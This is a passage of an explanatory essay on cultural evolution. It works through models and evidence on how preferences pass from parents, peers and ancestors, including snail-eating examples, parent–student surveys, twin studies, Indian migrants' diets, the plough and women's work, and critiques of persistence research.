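Prestige may do more to preserve arbitrary aversions than the model allows. A village elite might avoid snails because poor people eat them, much as some peoples rejected trousers as barbarian dress. Copying the elite would then steadily spread the aversion, however good snails tasted. Acerbi and de Courson accept that real-world prestige often favours particular traits, and think this strengthens their case for studying the traits themselves. But this aversion would come from who eats snails, so studying snails wouldn't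 reveal its cause.

### Prices, laws and travellers

Bisin and Verdier acknowledge that their 2001 model leaves out markets and public institutions. Their 2023 review lists the interaction between culture and institutions as one of the main subjects of the work that followed.

Prices can change what children learn without changing what their parents like. If chicken becomes cheap, people who love snails may stop cooking them, so their children have little chance to acquire the taste. Suppose eaters and avoiders both used to pass on their preference 60 per cent of the time, and cheap chicken cuts the eaters' rate to 20 per cent. As in the first worked example, avoiders then grow from a tenth of the village to half in six generations, even if nobody says anything against snails.

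Laws can change how much parents mind when their children's tastes differ from their own. If the village fines anyone who eats snails, a mother who enjoys them may be relieved that her son doesn't. In the version where parents choose their effort, reducing *V*₂ from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the final share of avoiders from 75 to 92 per cent. In the model, the share would return to 75 per cent if the village repealed the fine and parents minded as much as before, but it leaves out any shame that people learned while the fine was in force.

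The villagers in all these models copy only one another, but real villagers also meet people who still eat snails. Suppose that one in ten of the children whose parents fail to influence them copies a snail-eating traveller instead of a villager. With fixed success rates of 0.6 for avoiding parents and 0.2 for snail-eating parents, avoiders would take over completely if there were no travellers, but with travellers their share levels off at 89 per cent. If the travellers then stopped coming, the number of snail-eaters would fall by more than a third in the next generation.

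## What descent contributes to cultural change

In Bisin and Verdier's model, a parent is one of the people a child might take after. Parents have a larger role in many arguments about cultural change. If people inherit preferences much as they inherit land, ancestry and family size should predict what a population likes.

People who say that descent contributes to cultural change may mean that children resemble their parents, that societies resemble the societies they split from, or that the values of groups with more children displace those of groups with fewer.

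Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. Suppose everyone in the snail village loathes snails, and fifty families leave to found a new village, where everyone loathes snails too. The new village resembles the old one, but nobody in either resembles their own parents more than anyone else's. Now suppose a tenth of the families eat snails, all their children do too, and only these families emigrate. The new village is then the opposite of the old one, although every child in both has followed its parents. Large families do little to spread a group's way of life if most of the children abandon it as adults.

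### Two parents

Bisin and Verdier give each child one parent, but Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman also modeled children with two. Their table gives the chance that a child of each kind of couple acquires a trait. *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* (Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman, 2012) uses the same table to study pairs of traits that affect each other. Here is the table for snails, with two sets of invented numbers.

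| Who avoids snails | Chance that the child avoids them | Balanced copying | Copying that favours avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents | *b*₃ | 1 | 0.95 |
| Only the father | *b*₂ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Only the mother | *b*₁ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Neither | *b*₀ | 0 | 0.05 |

Let *q* be the share of avoiders among the parents. If people marry without regard to snails and all couples have equally many children, the share among the children is

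*b*₃*q*² + (*b*₁ + *b*₂)*q*(1 − *q*) + *b*₀(1 − *q*)².

With balanced copying this becomes *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*), which equals *q*. If a tenth of the parents avoid snails, so do a tenth of the children, and the share stays there as long as the copying rates hold, apart from chance changes in a small village. Fathers and mothers needn't have equal influence. The share would stay the same even if children in mixed families followed their mother nine times out of ten, because for every avoiding mother with a snail-eating husband there is an avoiding father with a snail-eating wife.

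The last column gives a different result. When a tenth of the villagers avoid snails, 1 per cent of couples both avoid them, 18 per cent are mixed and 81 per cent both eat them. Avoiders born to these three groups make up 0.95, 10.8 and 4.05 per cent of the next generation, so the share of avoiders rises from 10 to about 16 per cent. It passes half in the seventh generation and settles near 81 per cent.

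That final figure depends mostly on mixed families. If their children were as likely to eat snails as to avoid them, and the other numbers stayed the same, the share would settle at 50 per cent. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 31 points. Few parents would notice so small a difference, and a researcher would need about 200 mixed families to detect it reliably.

The 5 per cent of children who differ from two like-minded parents make up a quarter of all the avoiders in the first generation. Creanza and colleagues call these differences cultural mutation, and note that they can also represent learning from people outside the family. So even a table that lists only parents can include a good deal of change that didn't come from them.

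### How much children resemble their parents

In *Theory and observation in cultural transmission* (1982), Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and two colleagues tested their theory. They gave American undergraduates 38 questions on subjects from churchgoing to UFOs, and asked them to pass the same questions to their parents and two friends. Both parents replied for 203 students. The correlation between parents and students was 0.57 for religion and 0.32 for politics, and lower for entertainment, sports and everyday habits.

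*How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, a review of research methods, reports that the effects of the two parents mostly added together. When both of a student's parents had a trait, their combined effect was no larger than the sum of their separate effects. If effects were additive in the snail table, the figure for mixed families would average 0.5, halfway between 0.05 and 0.95.

In *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026) repeated the study at the University of Western Australia between 2020 and 2023. They surveyed 1,905 students and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. They did not ask about UFOs this time, and they combined the answers into eight broad traits.

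| Trait | Parent–student correlation | Friend–student correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Politics | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Environmentalism | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Health habits | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Film, television and social media | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Social life | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Music | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Reading | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The parent–student correlations for religion and politics are almost the same as those found forty years earlier, in 1982, on another continent. Students resembled their friends more than students did in 1982, when no correlation with friends was above 0.20. Apart from religion, the correlations with parents fall roughly in the range that psychologists find for food preferences. For music and reading, they are too weak to rule out chance.

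These findings all come from students at one university, nearly three quarters of them women, and many recruited no relatives. The correlations also don't show who influenced whom. Tamariz and colleagues point out that an environmentalist student may have converted her parents.

Similarity between friends is also hard to interpret because people choose friends who are already like them. In this survey, the students' friends even resembled the students' grandparents in religion and politics, though many of them had probably never met. Jewish students tended to have Jewish families and friends, and the same was true of Protestants. Some of the similarity between a student and her mother may therefore come from their shared community, and would exist even if the mother had never talked about religion.

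The survey also suggests how much a family's influence weakens over generations. In families where grandparents took part, the link in religiosity was 0.54 from grandparents to parents and 0.50 from parents to students, after allowing for the students' friends. Multiplying the two gives 0.27, the grandparents' influence on students through the parents. Grandparents had almost no direct influence beyond that. If the link between the students and their own children were also 0.50, the grandparents' influence on those children would be only about 0.14. A great-grandmother's religiosity would therefore be a poor guide to her great-grandchildren's beliefs, unless the people around them had kept the same religion too.

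### Resemblance and change

A population's values can change even when the correlation between parents and children is high. Suppose every child in a country were exactly half as devout as their parents. The country would become less religious, but the correlation would be 1 because the most devout parents would still have the most devout children.

Something like this happened in Britain. EBSCO's reference article *Cultural Transmission* quotes research in which young adults were 59 per cent as likely as their parents to belong to a religion, 54 per cent as likely to attend services and 56 per cent as likely to believe. The researchers thought the decline mainly affected children rather than adults who had once been religious.

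The Australian survey shows how parents can strongly influence a trait even while it declines. Tamariz and colleagues classed people as religious if their religiosity was above average, and estimated a student's chance of being religious. The chance was 10 per cent if neither the parents nor the friends were religious. Religious parents added 42 percentage points and religious friends added 18, so a student with both had a 70 per cent chance.

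Three in ten students with religious parents and friends were not religious themselves, while only one in ten with neither were religious. If half of the parents and half of the friends are religious, 40 per cent of the students will be. If every later generation followed the same figures, the share would fall to 25 per cent, even though parents matter more than twice as much as friends. This isn't a forecast, since the students may become more religious as they get older. But parents can be the strongest single influence on whether their children are religious even when more children leave religion than join it.

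The pattern was lopsided for politics as well. Students with right-wing parents and friends had about a 54 per cent chance of being right-wing themselves, while those with left-wing parents and friends had an 86 per cent chance of being left-wing. The survey can't show what else influenced the students, but teachers, the media and their own thinking are all possible.

### What genes add

Parents and children would resemble each other somewhat even if they had never met. The correlation from genes alone would be about half the genetic share of the variation, as with wariness of new foods. If genes account for 40 per cent of the variation in political views, they alone would produce a correlation of 0.20, about two thirds of the Australian figure of 0.31. People generally marry those who share their politics, which would make the genetic part larger.

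Researchers use twins to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up together. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.4. Doubling the difference gives the share of variation due to genes, which is 0.4. The shared home accounts for the remaining 0.2 of the identical twins' 0.6 correlation, and experiences that the twins don't share account for the other 0.4 of the variation.

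Tamariz and colleagues summarise such studies as showing that genes strongly influence religiosity in adults but not in children, for whom upbringing matters more. Political attitudes also have a substantial genetic component in adulthood. Parents may therefore seem to have more cultural influence when researchers survey their children at twelve than at forty. The Australian students were 21 on average, so some of the parental influence in that survey may not last.

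Religious affiliation is distinct from devoutness, and no gene specifies which religion someone belongs to. *Religious affiliation in twins and their parents*, an analysis of 3,810 pairs of Australian twins, found that several kinds of cultural inheritance pass on affiliation, with mothers having significantly more influence than fathers. The twins also shared influences unrelated to their parents' affiliation, which may have included a school or a neighbourhood. The twins' reports of their parents' affiliation were biased, so it is a strength of the later student survey that the parents answered for themselves.

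Adoption gives a more direct test, because adoptive parents bring up a child without passing on their genes. Willoughby and colleagues (2021) compared adoptive and biological families whose children were over thirty. They found that parents passed on most of the measured political attitudes both genetically and non-genetically. The largest effects of upbringing were on political orientation and egalitarianism, and the largest genetic effects were on religiousness and social liberalism. So parents have some lasting cultural influence, but less than the raw correlations suggest.

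Cultural transmission can also be mistaken for genetic inheritance. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman showed in 1973 that a trait can look highly heritable even if parents pass it on purely by example. According to *Missing compared to what?*, a review of heritability research, the usual statistical models rarely specify what the environment consists of. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman took it to be the parents' own trait, so a mother's piety, for example, was part of her daughter's environment. That is an improvement, but parents have many other qualities that could affect a child. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, a twin study can similarly attribute some of the effects of that treatment to genes.

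### Parents as a brake

If balanced copying from parents does not change how common a preference is, it should also slow any change caused by other forces. Suppose the share of people who avoid snails would rise from 10 to 20 per cent in a generation if all children copied an elite that hates snails. If half the children instead copied their parents in a balanced way, the share would reach only 15 per cent.

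Henrich gets the same result for skills. In his model of Tasmanian crafts, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person on the island. He then lets people do so only a fraction *p* of the time and copy their parents otherwise. The average skill now changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = *p*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)].

This is his earlier equation multiplied by *p*. With 4,000 learners and *p* = 0.5, the hard craft in the earlier example improves by about 0.43β per generation instead of 0.87β. With 800 learners, it declines by 0.37β instead of 0.74β. Copying parents slows the change in both cases but doesn't reverse its direction.

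The result depends on an assumption, though. People who copy the island's best bone-worker typically end up worse than he is, by the amount α. The equation has no such loss for people who copy their parents, so it treats them as ending up, on average, just as skilled as their parents were. If they lost as much in copying as everyone else, the change would be

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + *p* ln *N*).

With 4,000 learners and *p* at a half, the hard craft would then lose 3.3β per generation instead of gaining 0.43β. Copying parents would reverse the craft's improvement rather than just slow it, because a child who copies an ordinary father loses skill without starting from an exceptional example. Perhaps children do copy parents more accurately, since they have years to watch them, but Henrich's conclusion depends on it.

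Preferences fit the assumption better than crafts do, because a girl who copies her mother's refusal to eat snails is unlikely to do it less well than her mother. The result can still fail if the children of mixed couples copy one preference more often than the other, as in the last column of the snail table. Suppose snails are coming into fashion, and half of the children follow the fashion while the rest follow their parents. If only 6 per cent of the first group avoid snails but 16 per cent of the second do, the overall share of avoiders rises from 10 to 11 per cent, even though the fashion favours eating snails.

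How much descent slows cultural change depends on how much people learn from their parents, which anthropologists dispute. In 1986 Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza estimated how children learned practical skills among the Aka, foragers in the Central African Republic. Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024) report in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* that parents were extremely important, and that later studies confirmed and refined this finding. Henrich was less convinced in 2004. He cited estimates that parents account for 70 to 80 per cent of the transmission of craft skills in some small societies, but also work that put their contribution to adult behaviour at about 5 per cent. He thought criticisms of how researchers had collected the data counted against the high figures.

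Both could be partly right if people learn in stages. Henrich suggests that young children may learn the basics from their parents and then, as adolescents, revise them by copying admired adults. Once most people use the same methods, adolescents have little to revise, so adults would do what their parents did, and it would look to a researcher as though parents had taught them everything. The later stage would be visible only when an admired adult started doing something new.

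### Societies with common ancestors

When a society splits, both halves inherit its habits. They may keep them for centuries, as the daughter villages of the snail-haters might, because every child grows up among people who share them. This depends much less on parents than a strong resemblance between parents and children does. A child can learn an aversion to snails just as well from an aunt or a neighbour, and the society will still resemble its ancestor.

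Researchers often use language as a record of these splits. Most children learn the language of the people who bring them up, and related languages can preserve signs of a common origin for thousands of years. Fogarty and colleagues report that genetic and cultural data broadly agree about the history of human populations, but that much of the basic theory for family trees built from cultural traits is still missing. A language tree is also a simplification, because a society may inherit its language from its ancestors and adopt recipes from its neighbours.

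Guglielmino, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used language in this way in *Cultural variation in Africa* (1995). They tested whether each of 47 traits in 277 African societies varied with language, natural environment or geographic proximity. Family and kinship traits mostly varied with language, and the researchers concluded that families had probably passed these traits on with little change. That inference mixes two of the claims about descent. A rule about who inherits cattle can follow a language group because fathers teach it to sons or because elders enforce it on everyone, and both would produce the same correlation with language.

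Mathew and Perreault (2015) compared how well environment and cultural history explained the behaviour of 172 Native American societies in western North America at the time of European contact. They found that history usually explained more, and concluded that behaviour had persisted for millennia within cultural lineages. In 2016 Towner, Grote and Borgerhoff Mulder criticised the statistical models behind these results, and Mathew and Perreault defended their conclusion.

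Any comparison of history with environment is difficult because related societies often live near one another, in places that are alike in ways nobody has measured. Two neighbouring peoples may both dry salmon because their grandparents did, or because their rivers have a similar run of fish in the same month. If the researchers recorded rainfall and temperature but not the timing of the salmon, they will attribute the similarity to history. Crude measures of history would cause the opposite error. The comparison is therefore good evidence that societies don't simply work out their habits afresh from their surroundings, but weaker evidence of how much history and environment each contribute.

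In the economics working paper *Cultural Evolution*, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) propose that people who migrate, or whose economy changes, are left with inherited traits that no longer suit their conditions. Some parents then pass on adapted traits, neighbours borrow from one another, and groups with better-suited traits leave more descendants. They predict that two societies will differ more the more their ancestors' environments differed, and they find support for this in folklore, music and other measures of culture. They also predict that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations will have more cultural variety within them, and they find some support for this.

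On this account, an old environment can influence a society that has since left it, which is a form of descent. But the evidence comes from comparing societies as they are now, or as folklorists found them. Peoples whose ancestors lived far apart may also have had different neighbours and conquerors ever since, and all of these differences are hard to allow for. Folk tales may also last longer than tastes in food, since people can keep telling a story without giving anything up.

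Common ancestry complicates any comparison of societies, even for researchers with no interest in descent, because related societies may have inherited the same customs. Francis Galton raised this problem in 1888, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a survey of marriage customs from several hundred peoples. Galton asked how many of them had developed their customs independently.

Suppose a researcher finds 20 societies, of which 10 herd cattle and 10 don't. All 10 herding societies forbid horsemeat and none of the others do. If these were 20 independent cases, a match this exact would happen by chance only about once in 185,000 times, and the researcher would look for a reason why herders dislike eating horse. Now suppose the 10 herding societies all descend from one people who happened to have both traits, and the other 10 from a people who had neither. The 20 societies then count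 as only two independent cases, and when two peoples differ in both traits, the herders will be the ones who forbid horsemeat half the time by chance.

The same caution applies to Fessler and Navarrete's survey of food taboos. Its 78 cultures count as 78 separate pieces of evidence only if each developed its taboos independently. Researchers can reduce the problem by placing societies on a family tree and counting how many times a trait changed, rather than how many societies have it now. If herders on several distant branches gave up horsemeat after they began keeping cattle, that pattern would be worth explaining. Borrowing makes these changes hard to count, because a habit that two branches seem to have developed independently may have spread from one to the other, for example through trade.

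### Larger families

Differences in family size can change a population's values only to the extent that children keep their parents' views. Suppose 30 per cent of families hold traditional views and have three children each, while the rest have two. If every child agrees with its parents, the traditional share rises to 39 per cent in one generation. If instead 40 per cent of the children from traditional families drop those views and 5 per cent of the other children adopt them, the share falls to about 27 per cent. With equal family sizes, it would have fallen to about 22 per cent.

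So large families can make a society more traditional than it would otherwise be, even as it becomes less traditional every year. Vogl and Freese (2020) found roughly this in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, people from larger families were more conservative about abortion and same-sex marriage. Vogl and Freese estimated that 54.8 million American adults opposed same-sex marriage in 2018, and that 46.9 million would have if views on it had been unrelated to family size. Opposition had still fallen a long way since the question was first included in the survey.

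The effect was limited to issues of this kind. Vogl and Freese attribute much of it to the greater religiosity and lower education of people from large families, so the number of siblings itself may have little influence.

Children often abandon their parents' views. This common objection to arguments from fertility is much stronger against forecasts than against the estimate for 2018. Vogl and Freese looked at what grown children from large families believed, so their figures already included those who had abandoned their parents' views. But if the next generation does so at a higher rate, the advantage of large families will shrink, and we can't predict from today's birth rates whether that will happen.

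In the British figures, children are 56 per cent as likely to believe as their parents. To keep their numbers steady, believers would need about 1.8 times as many children as they would without this loss. Few religious groups in rich countries have families that large, though some small and strict ones do.

Those groups may also be better at keeping their children in the religion, but strict parenting isn't a reliable way to do it. *The transmission of religious values*, a chapter in a book on European values, reports that Dutch people whose parents monitored them strictly were less likely to attend church as adults, while a warm relationship with parents went with successful transmission. It adds that children are likely to reject their parents' religion as they grow up if the society around them doesn't support it. A group that lives apart, runs its own schools and marries within the group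 can provide that support itself, but a family whose children attend an ordinary local school depends on its neighbours for it.

Values can also spread without large families, as the habit of having few children did in Italy. *Achievement Bias in the Evolution of Preferences* (Castronova, 2002) measures a taste's success by how easily the people who have it can pass it to the young, whether or not the young are their own children. People who like work earn more than people who like leisure, and if money helps them influence the next generation, the liking for work will spread. Tastes that lead people to power, or to a job in broadcasting, would spread the same way. The model implies that the young can end up with tastes that make them less happy than the ones they would have chosen if their elders' achievements hadn't influenced them.

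## Whether preferences outlast the conditions that produced them

Cultural persistence is the survival of a preference or norm after the conditions that produced it have gone. Many preferences were useful when people first acquired them, but elders who are rich, numerous or admired can keep a preference going whether or not it is still useful. For example, villagers might have given up snails because a parasite was making people ill, and their great-grandchildren might still refuse snails after the parasite has died out.

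Persistence is hard to measure in people who stay where they are, because their surroundings usually change slowly and in many ways at once. Researchers therefore often study people who moved to another region, because their surroundings changed within days.

### Rice-eaters in wheat country

In 1943 a famine in Bengal killed between 1.5 and 4 million people. Large supplies of wheat and millet reached the province, but an official inquiry found that most people would not eat them at home in place of rice, and wheat was spoiling in the grain stores. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, quotes the inquiry and measures how much nourishment hungry people give up to eat familiar food.

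Atkin used two Indian national surveys from the 1980s, which recorded what 240,040 households ate from a list of 169 foods. Nearly two thirds of these households consumed fewer calories than the official standard for an adequate diet. In about 6 per cent of them, the husband or wife had moved from another state. The surveyors visited ten households in each village or city block, so he could compare migrants with neighbours who paid the same prices. He also allowed for differences in food spending, family size, ages and type of work.

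Indian states differ greatly in what people eat. The price of rice relative to wheat was similar in Kerala and Punjab, but people in Kerala ate 13 times as much rice as wheat, and people in Punjab ate 10 times as much wheat as rice. Many families that moved between such places kept buying their old staple, even where another food would have fed more people for the same money.

| Migrant households | Calories compared with similar neighbours |
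|---|---|
| All | 1.6% fewer |
| Those whose home state's diet gave fewer calories per rupee than the local diet | 3.2% fewer |
| The same, where both husband and wife were migrants | 7.2% fewer |
| The quarter whose home diet was the best value in their new village | 2.1% more |

*Sticky Traditions* (Giuliano, 2026), a review of economists' research on cultural norms, cites a 7 per cent loss of calories but does not mention that this applies only to the worst-placed migrants. The loss was serious for them because their median intake was only 2,156 calories a day. Atkin estimates that it would have been 2,317 if they had shared their neighbours' tastes.

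The migrants' tastes seem to explain the loss better than unfamiliarity with the local foods or how to cook them. Women usually buy and prepare the food in India, so if unfamiliarity were the cause, the loss should have been greatest when the wife was the newcomer. Among migrants with unsuitable tastes, it was 1.9 per cent when only the wife had moved and 3.3 per cent when only the husband had. Atkin thinks husbands had more say over what the family ate, which would explain this difference if taste was the cause.

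The migrants took price into account. Those whose home foods were poor value had diets that resembled their home state's only about half as closely as other migrants' diets did. This suggests a preference rather than an aversion, because an aversion would have kept them from weighing the price at all.

The effect also faded. Households whose latest migrant had arrived at least twenty years earlier had no average loss, and those with unsuitable tastes consumed 1.7 per cent fewer calories than their neighbours, about half the figure for all migrants with such tastes. Atkin didn't follow the same families over time, so some of the difference could come from who migrated in earlier decades. The people most attached to their local food may also have stayed at home, in which case data on migrants would understate how strong that attachment is among Indians in general.

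These results are good evidence that a person's taste can outlast the conditions that produced it by decades. They don't show whether the migrants' grandchildren will share that taste. Atkin notes that people in the Old World adopted crops from the Americas over several centuries and ate better as a result, so he suspects that food cultures weaken over many generations.

### Ploughs and women's work

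In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed a much longer case of persistence. Farming with hoes and digging sticks takes a lot of labour but no great strength, and women do much of the work. A plough takes upper-body strength, either to pull it or to control the animal that does. Ploughing also reduces the need for weeding, which was commonly women's work, and a woman can't easily stop a team of oxen to pick up a crying baby. Boserup argued that men in plough societies therefore worked in the fields while women worked at home, and that people eventually came to believe women belonged at home. The belief survived after most people had left farming.

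Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested this idea across the world. They matched records of traditional farming in 1,265 ethnic groups to 7,612 modern languages, then used a map of where speakers live to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors used the plough. They then compared countries, allowing for differences in income, climate, land quality, and how people's ancestors had lived and governed themselves.

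In 2000, women's labour force participation was about 12 percentage points lower in countries where everyone had plough-using ancestors than in countries where nobody did, against an average of 51 per cent across all countries. The share of firms with a woman among their main owners was about 15 points lower, against an average of 35 per cent, and women's share of seats in parliament was about 5 points lower, against an average of 12 per cent. The parliament result is the least secure, because it appeared only after the researchers allowed for other differences between countries.

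Societies that already wanted women at home might have been readier to take up the plough. To account for this, Alesina and colleagues looked at which crops the ancestors' land could grow. Ploughing helps much more with wheat, barley and rye, which require farmers to prepare a lot of ground in a short time, than with sorghum and millet. Soil and climate determine which of these crops will grow, and beliefs about women don't affect soil or climate. When the researchers predicted plough use from the crops and compared countries using those predictions, the gap in women's employment rose to about 22 points.

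But this method works only if the crops affect women's work solely through the plough, and Alesina and colleagues' own figures give reason to doubt that. Land suited to sorghum and millet was associated with about 19 points more women in the labour force, but not with less use of the plough. Such land seems to differ from wheat country in some other way that affects women's work, and part of the 22-point estimate may reflect that difference rather than the plough. The simpler estimate of 12 points is safer to quote.

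Studies of this kind measure whether differences between peoples last, and a difference can last while everybody's preferences change. Suppose the share of women in paid work rises from 20 to 60 per cent in a plough country and from 32 to 72 per cent in a hoe country. The gap is still 12 points, but the share in each country has risen by 40 points. In Europe and the United States, where most people's ancestors used ploughs, women's position changed greatly in the later twentieth century.

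Laws and markets could also maintain the gap without anyone inheriting a belief. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn therefore looked at the children of immigrants to Europe and the United States, who had grown up under the same laws. Those whose ancestors used the plough had less equal views of men's and women's roles, and the women among them were less likely to work. This is better evidence that people passed on a value, though immigrant families often live near others from the same country, so the children may have learned it partly from neighbours. In a blog post for their publisher, the researchers warn against concluding that only history matters.

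### When neighbouring places resemble each other

Neighbouring places tend to have similar weather, crops, languages, religions and incomes. Maps of two unrelated things can therefore match well. This is a geographical form of Galton's problem, in which societies that share an ancestor are not independent cases.

Suppose a researcher compares two habits, eating snails and painting doors blue, across 100 districts. The habits are unrelated, but their correlation happens to be 0.3. If the districts were independent, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero only about once in 400 tries, so the researcher would conclude that the habits are related. Now suppose the districts lie in ten valleys, and people in the same valley have much the same habits. The researcher in effect has ten cases, and chance would produce such a correlation about two times in five.

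The economic historian Morgan Kelly raised this objection to research on persistence, and later developed it with the econometrician Timothy Conley. Kelly replaced the historical data in published studies with random noise that varied smoothly from place to place. The noise often predicted the modern outcome better than the historical data did.

A cruder check is to leave out regions and see whether a result holds, but this can be hard to interpret. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans whose ancestors lived where slave traders took the most captives are less trusting today. Kelly pointed out that the result is no longer statistically significant without Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. But these countries supplied about a quarter of the people surveyed, and the slave trade was especially heavy there, so the result could lose significance without them even if the slave trade did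 reduce trust.

A weakness of the plough study is that its 165 countries provide far fewer than 165 independent tests, because nearly all Europeans had plough-using ancestors and few people in sub-Saharan Africa did. The gap in women's employment was still about 13 points when the researchers compared countries only with others on the same continent, and they found similar results within countries. But neighbouring countries on the same continent also resemble one another, so the same-continent comparisons aren't fully independent either.

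Studying immigrants' children doesn't remove the problem either. A thousand people in one American city may have parents from only ten countries, several of them neighbors. For a question about ancestral farming, the sample is closer to ten cases than to a thousand.

Atkin's study is much less vulnerable to accidental resemblances between maps. Its result depends on the match between where migrants came from and where they went, so the same taste for rice can be a burden in one village and an advantage in another. Coincidence is unlikely to produce that pattern. The study also compares families who live a few doors apart.

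Giuliano argues that a claim about persistence is more convincing when several methods support it, such as comparisons of countries, of people within a country and of immigrants' children. This is right if the methods have different weaknesses, but if they all rely on the same map of ancestral conditions, a single geographic coincidence could bias the results of every one.

Studies can also underestimate the influence of the past. Parent–child correlations miss whatever every family teaches, and comparisons between places miss any influence that reached all of them equally. So the past could have had a small effect on the differences between peoples and still have had a large effect on what they all want.

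### When copying one's elders pays

If the world never changed, children could copy their elders instead of working things out for themselves. Old advice becomes less useful as the world changes. Anthropologists have modelled this trade-off since the 1980s, and a simple model shows how much change it takes before learning for oneself works better than following tradition.

Suppose only one way of cooking snails kills the current parasite. In each generation, a new parasite arrives with probability *u*, and none of the methods then in use works against it. A villager who uses the right method gains 1, and one who doesn't gains nothing. He can find the right method by experiment, losing *c* through illness and wasted dinners, or he can copy a random elder without that loss.

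If all the elders experimented, they all found the method that was right in their time, and copying one of them fails only if a new parasite has arrived since. Copying is then the better choice as long as *u* is less than *c*. But as more people copy, more elders are passing on a method that nobody has checked lately. The two strategies do equally well when the share of villagers who experiment is

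(1 − *c*)*u* / [*c*(1 − *u*)].

With a cost of 0.3, this gives the following shares.

| Chance that conditions change in a generation | Villagers who experiment |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 30% or more | everyone |

Nearly everyone can live by tradition in a steady world, but nobody should in an unsteady one. When copying and experimenting are in balance, tradition doesn't make the village any better off, because copiers and experimenters both gain 0.7 on average, the same as everyone would gain if nobody copied.

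In 2021 Giuliano and Nunn tested the idea that peoples with a more changeable past should care less about tradition. They measured how much the climate of each people's ancestral lands had varied from one generation to the next. According to Charnysh's *What Explains Cultural Transmission across Generations?*, they divided the years from 500 to 1900 into twenty-year generations. Giuliano's review describes four tests.

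The first test used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries how important it is to keep up tradition. People whose ancestors had lived with a less stable climate thought it less important. The second test compared old and modern customs. Women's work, polygamy and marriage between relatives had changed more in countries with an unstable ancestral climate. The third compared children of immigrants living in the same American city. Those with ancestors from unstable climates were less likely to marry someone of the same ancestry or to speak the family's old language at home. The last test looked at Indigenous people in the United States and Canada. Those whose people's lands had had an unstable climate were less likely to speak their traditional language, even compared with Indigenous people of other ancestry living in the same place.

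It is encouraging that all four results point in the same direction, especially as the people and customs differ so much. But climate varies smoothly across the map, so Kelly's objection applies to all four. A changeable climate could also have weakened traditions in other ways, such as by making people move and mix with strangers. The studies support the theory but don't settle how much of a people's conservatism it explains.

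If the theory is right, the people most attached to tradition will be those whose traditions served them well for a long time. If their world then changes suddenly, they will be the slowest to notice that the old advice has stopped working.

### A taste as a rule of thumb

The old conditions can influence a villager even if she copies no one, because they may have left her with a preference. In *Preferences as Heuristics*, Mohlin and Rigos (2024) model how such a preference can adapt to the conditions people live in, even though it sometimes leads them to make mistakes.

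People in the model are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them, but they sometimes misjudge it. A taste for the option makes them choose it more often whether it is good or bad for them, so they miss fewer good opportunities and accept more bad ones. The best taste to have depends on which mistake is more harmful and more common.

Suppose a good snail is worth 1 to a villager and a bad one costs her 1, and that she eats a snail with probability

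1/(1 + e^(−(*x* + *k*))),

where *x* is the snail's true value, 1 or −1, and *k* is her taste for snails. If four snails in five are good, the best value of *k* is about 1.8.

| | No taste either way | A taste of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of eating a good snail | 73% | 94% |
| Chance of eating a bad snail | 27% | 69% |
| Average gain per snail offered, if 80% are good | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Average gain per snail offered, if 20% are good | −0.07 | −0.36 |

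The taste makes her eat far more bad snails, but she also misses few good ones, and she comes out ahead. If the parasite arrives and only one snail in five is good, the same taste leaves her worse off than having no taste at all. She would then do best with an equally strong dislike. Someone who could always tell good snails from bad would need no taste in either case.

Mohlin and Rigos use the model to explain why people mind lying less in countries where fraud and tax evasion are common. If liars are seldom caught, a strong dislike of lying does people more harm than good. But causation could also run the other way, since people who don't mind lying will presumably commit more fraud.

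The model predicts the taste that people will end up with once it has fully adapted to their conditions, but not how many generations that takes, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence of persistence. Atkin's migrants may be partway through such an adjustment, with tastes that suited the old prices and are slowly adapting to the new ones.

### Changed minds and new generations

When conditions change, a population's preferences can adjust in two ways. People can change their minds, or older people can die and younger people with different preferences can replace them, which is called cohort replacement. Cohort replacement is slow, and its speed can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

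Suppose there are equal numbers of adults at every age from 20 to 80. Disapproval of some practice rises evenly with age, from 20 per cent of the youngest to 80 per cent of the oldest, and nobody changes their mind. Each year the oldest sixtieth of adults die and are replaced by young adults, whose rate of disapproval is 60 points lower, so overall disapproval falls by one point a year. If a survey finds it falling by three points a year, most of the change must come from people changing their minds.

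Observing directly whether preferences last requires interviewing the same people repeatedly, and two interviews aren't enough. Someone who approves of a practice in one year and disapproves two years later may have changed her mind, or she may have been in a bad mood or misread the question. A third interview helps to distinguish these. If she changed her mind, her third answer should be closer to her second than to her first, but if she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, the third should be no closer to one than to the other.

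The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey applied this reasoning in 2020 to a wide range of questions that the same Americans had answered three times for the General Social Survey. Most of the changes in people's answers didn't last. Lasting change was somewhat more likely among younger people and on prominent public issues. This suggests that cohort replacement accounts for much of the change in public attitudes in ordinary times, though interviews over a few years can't rule out changes of mind that take decades.

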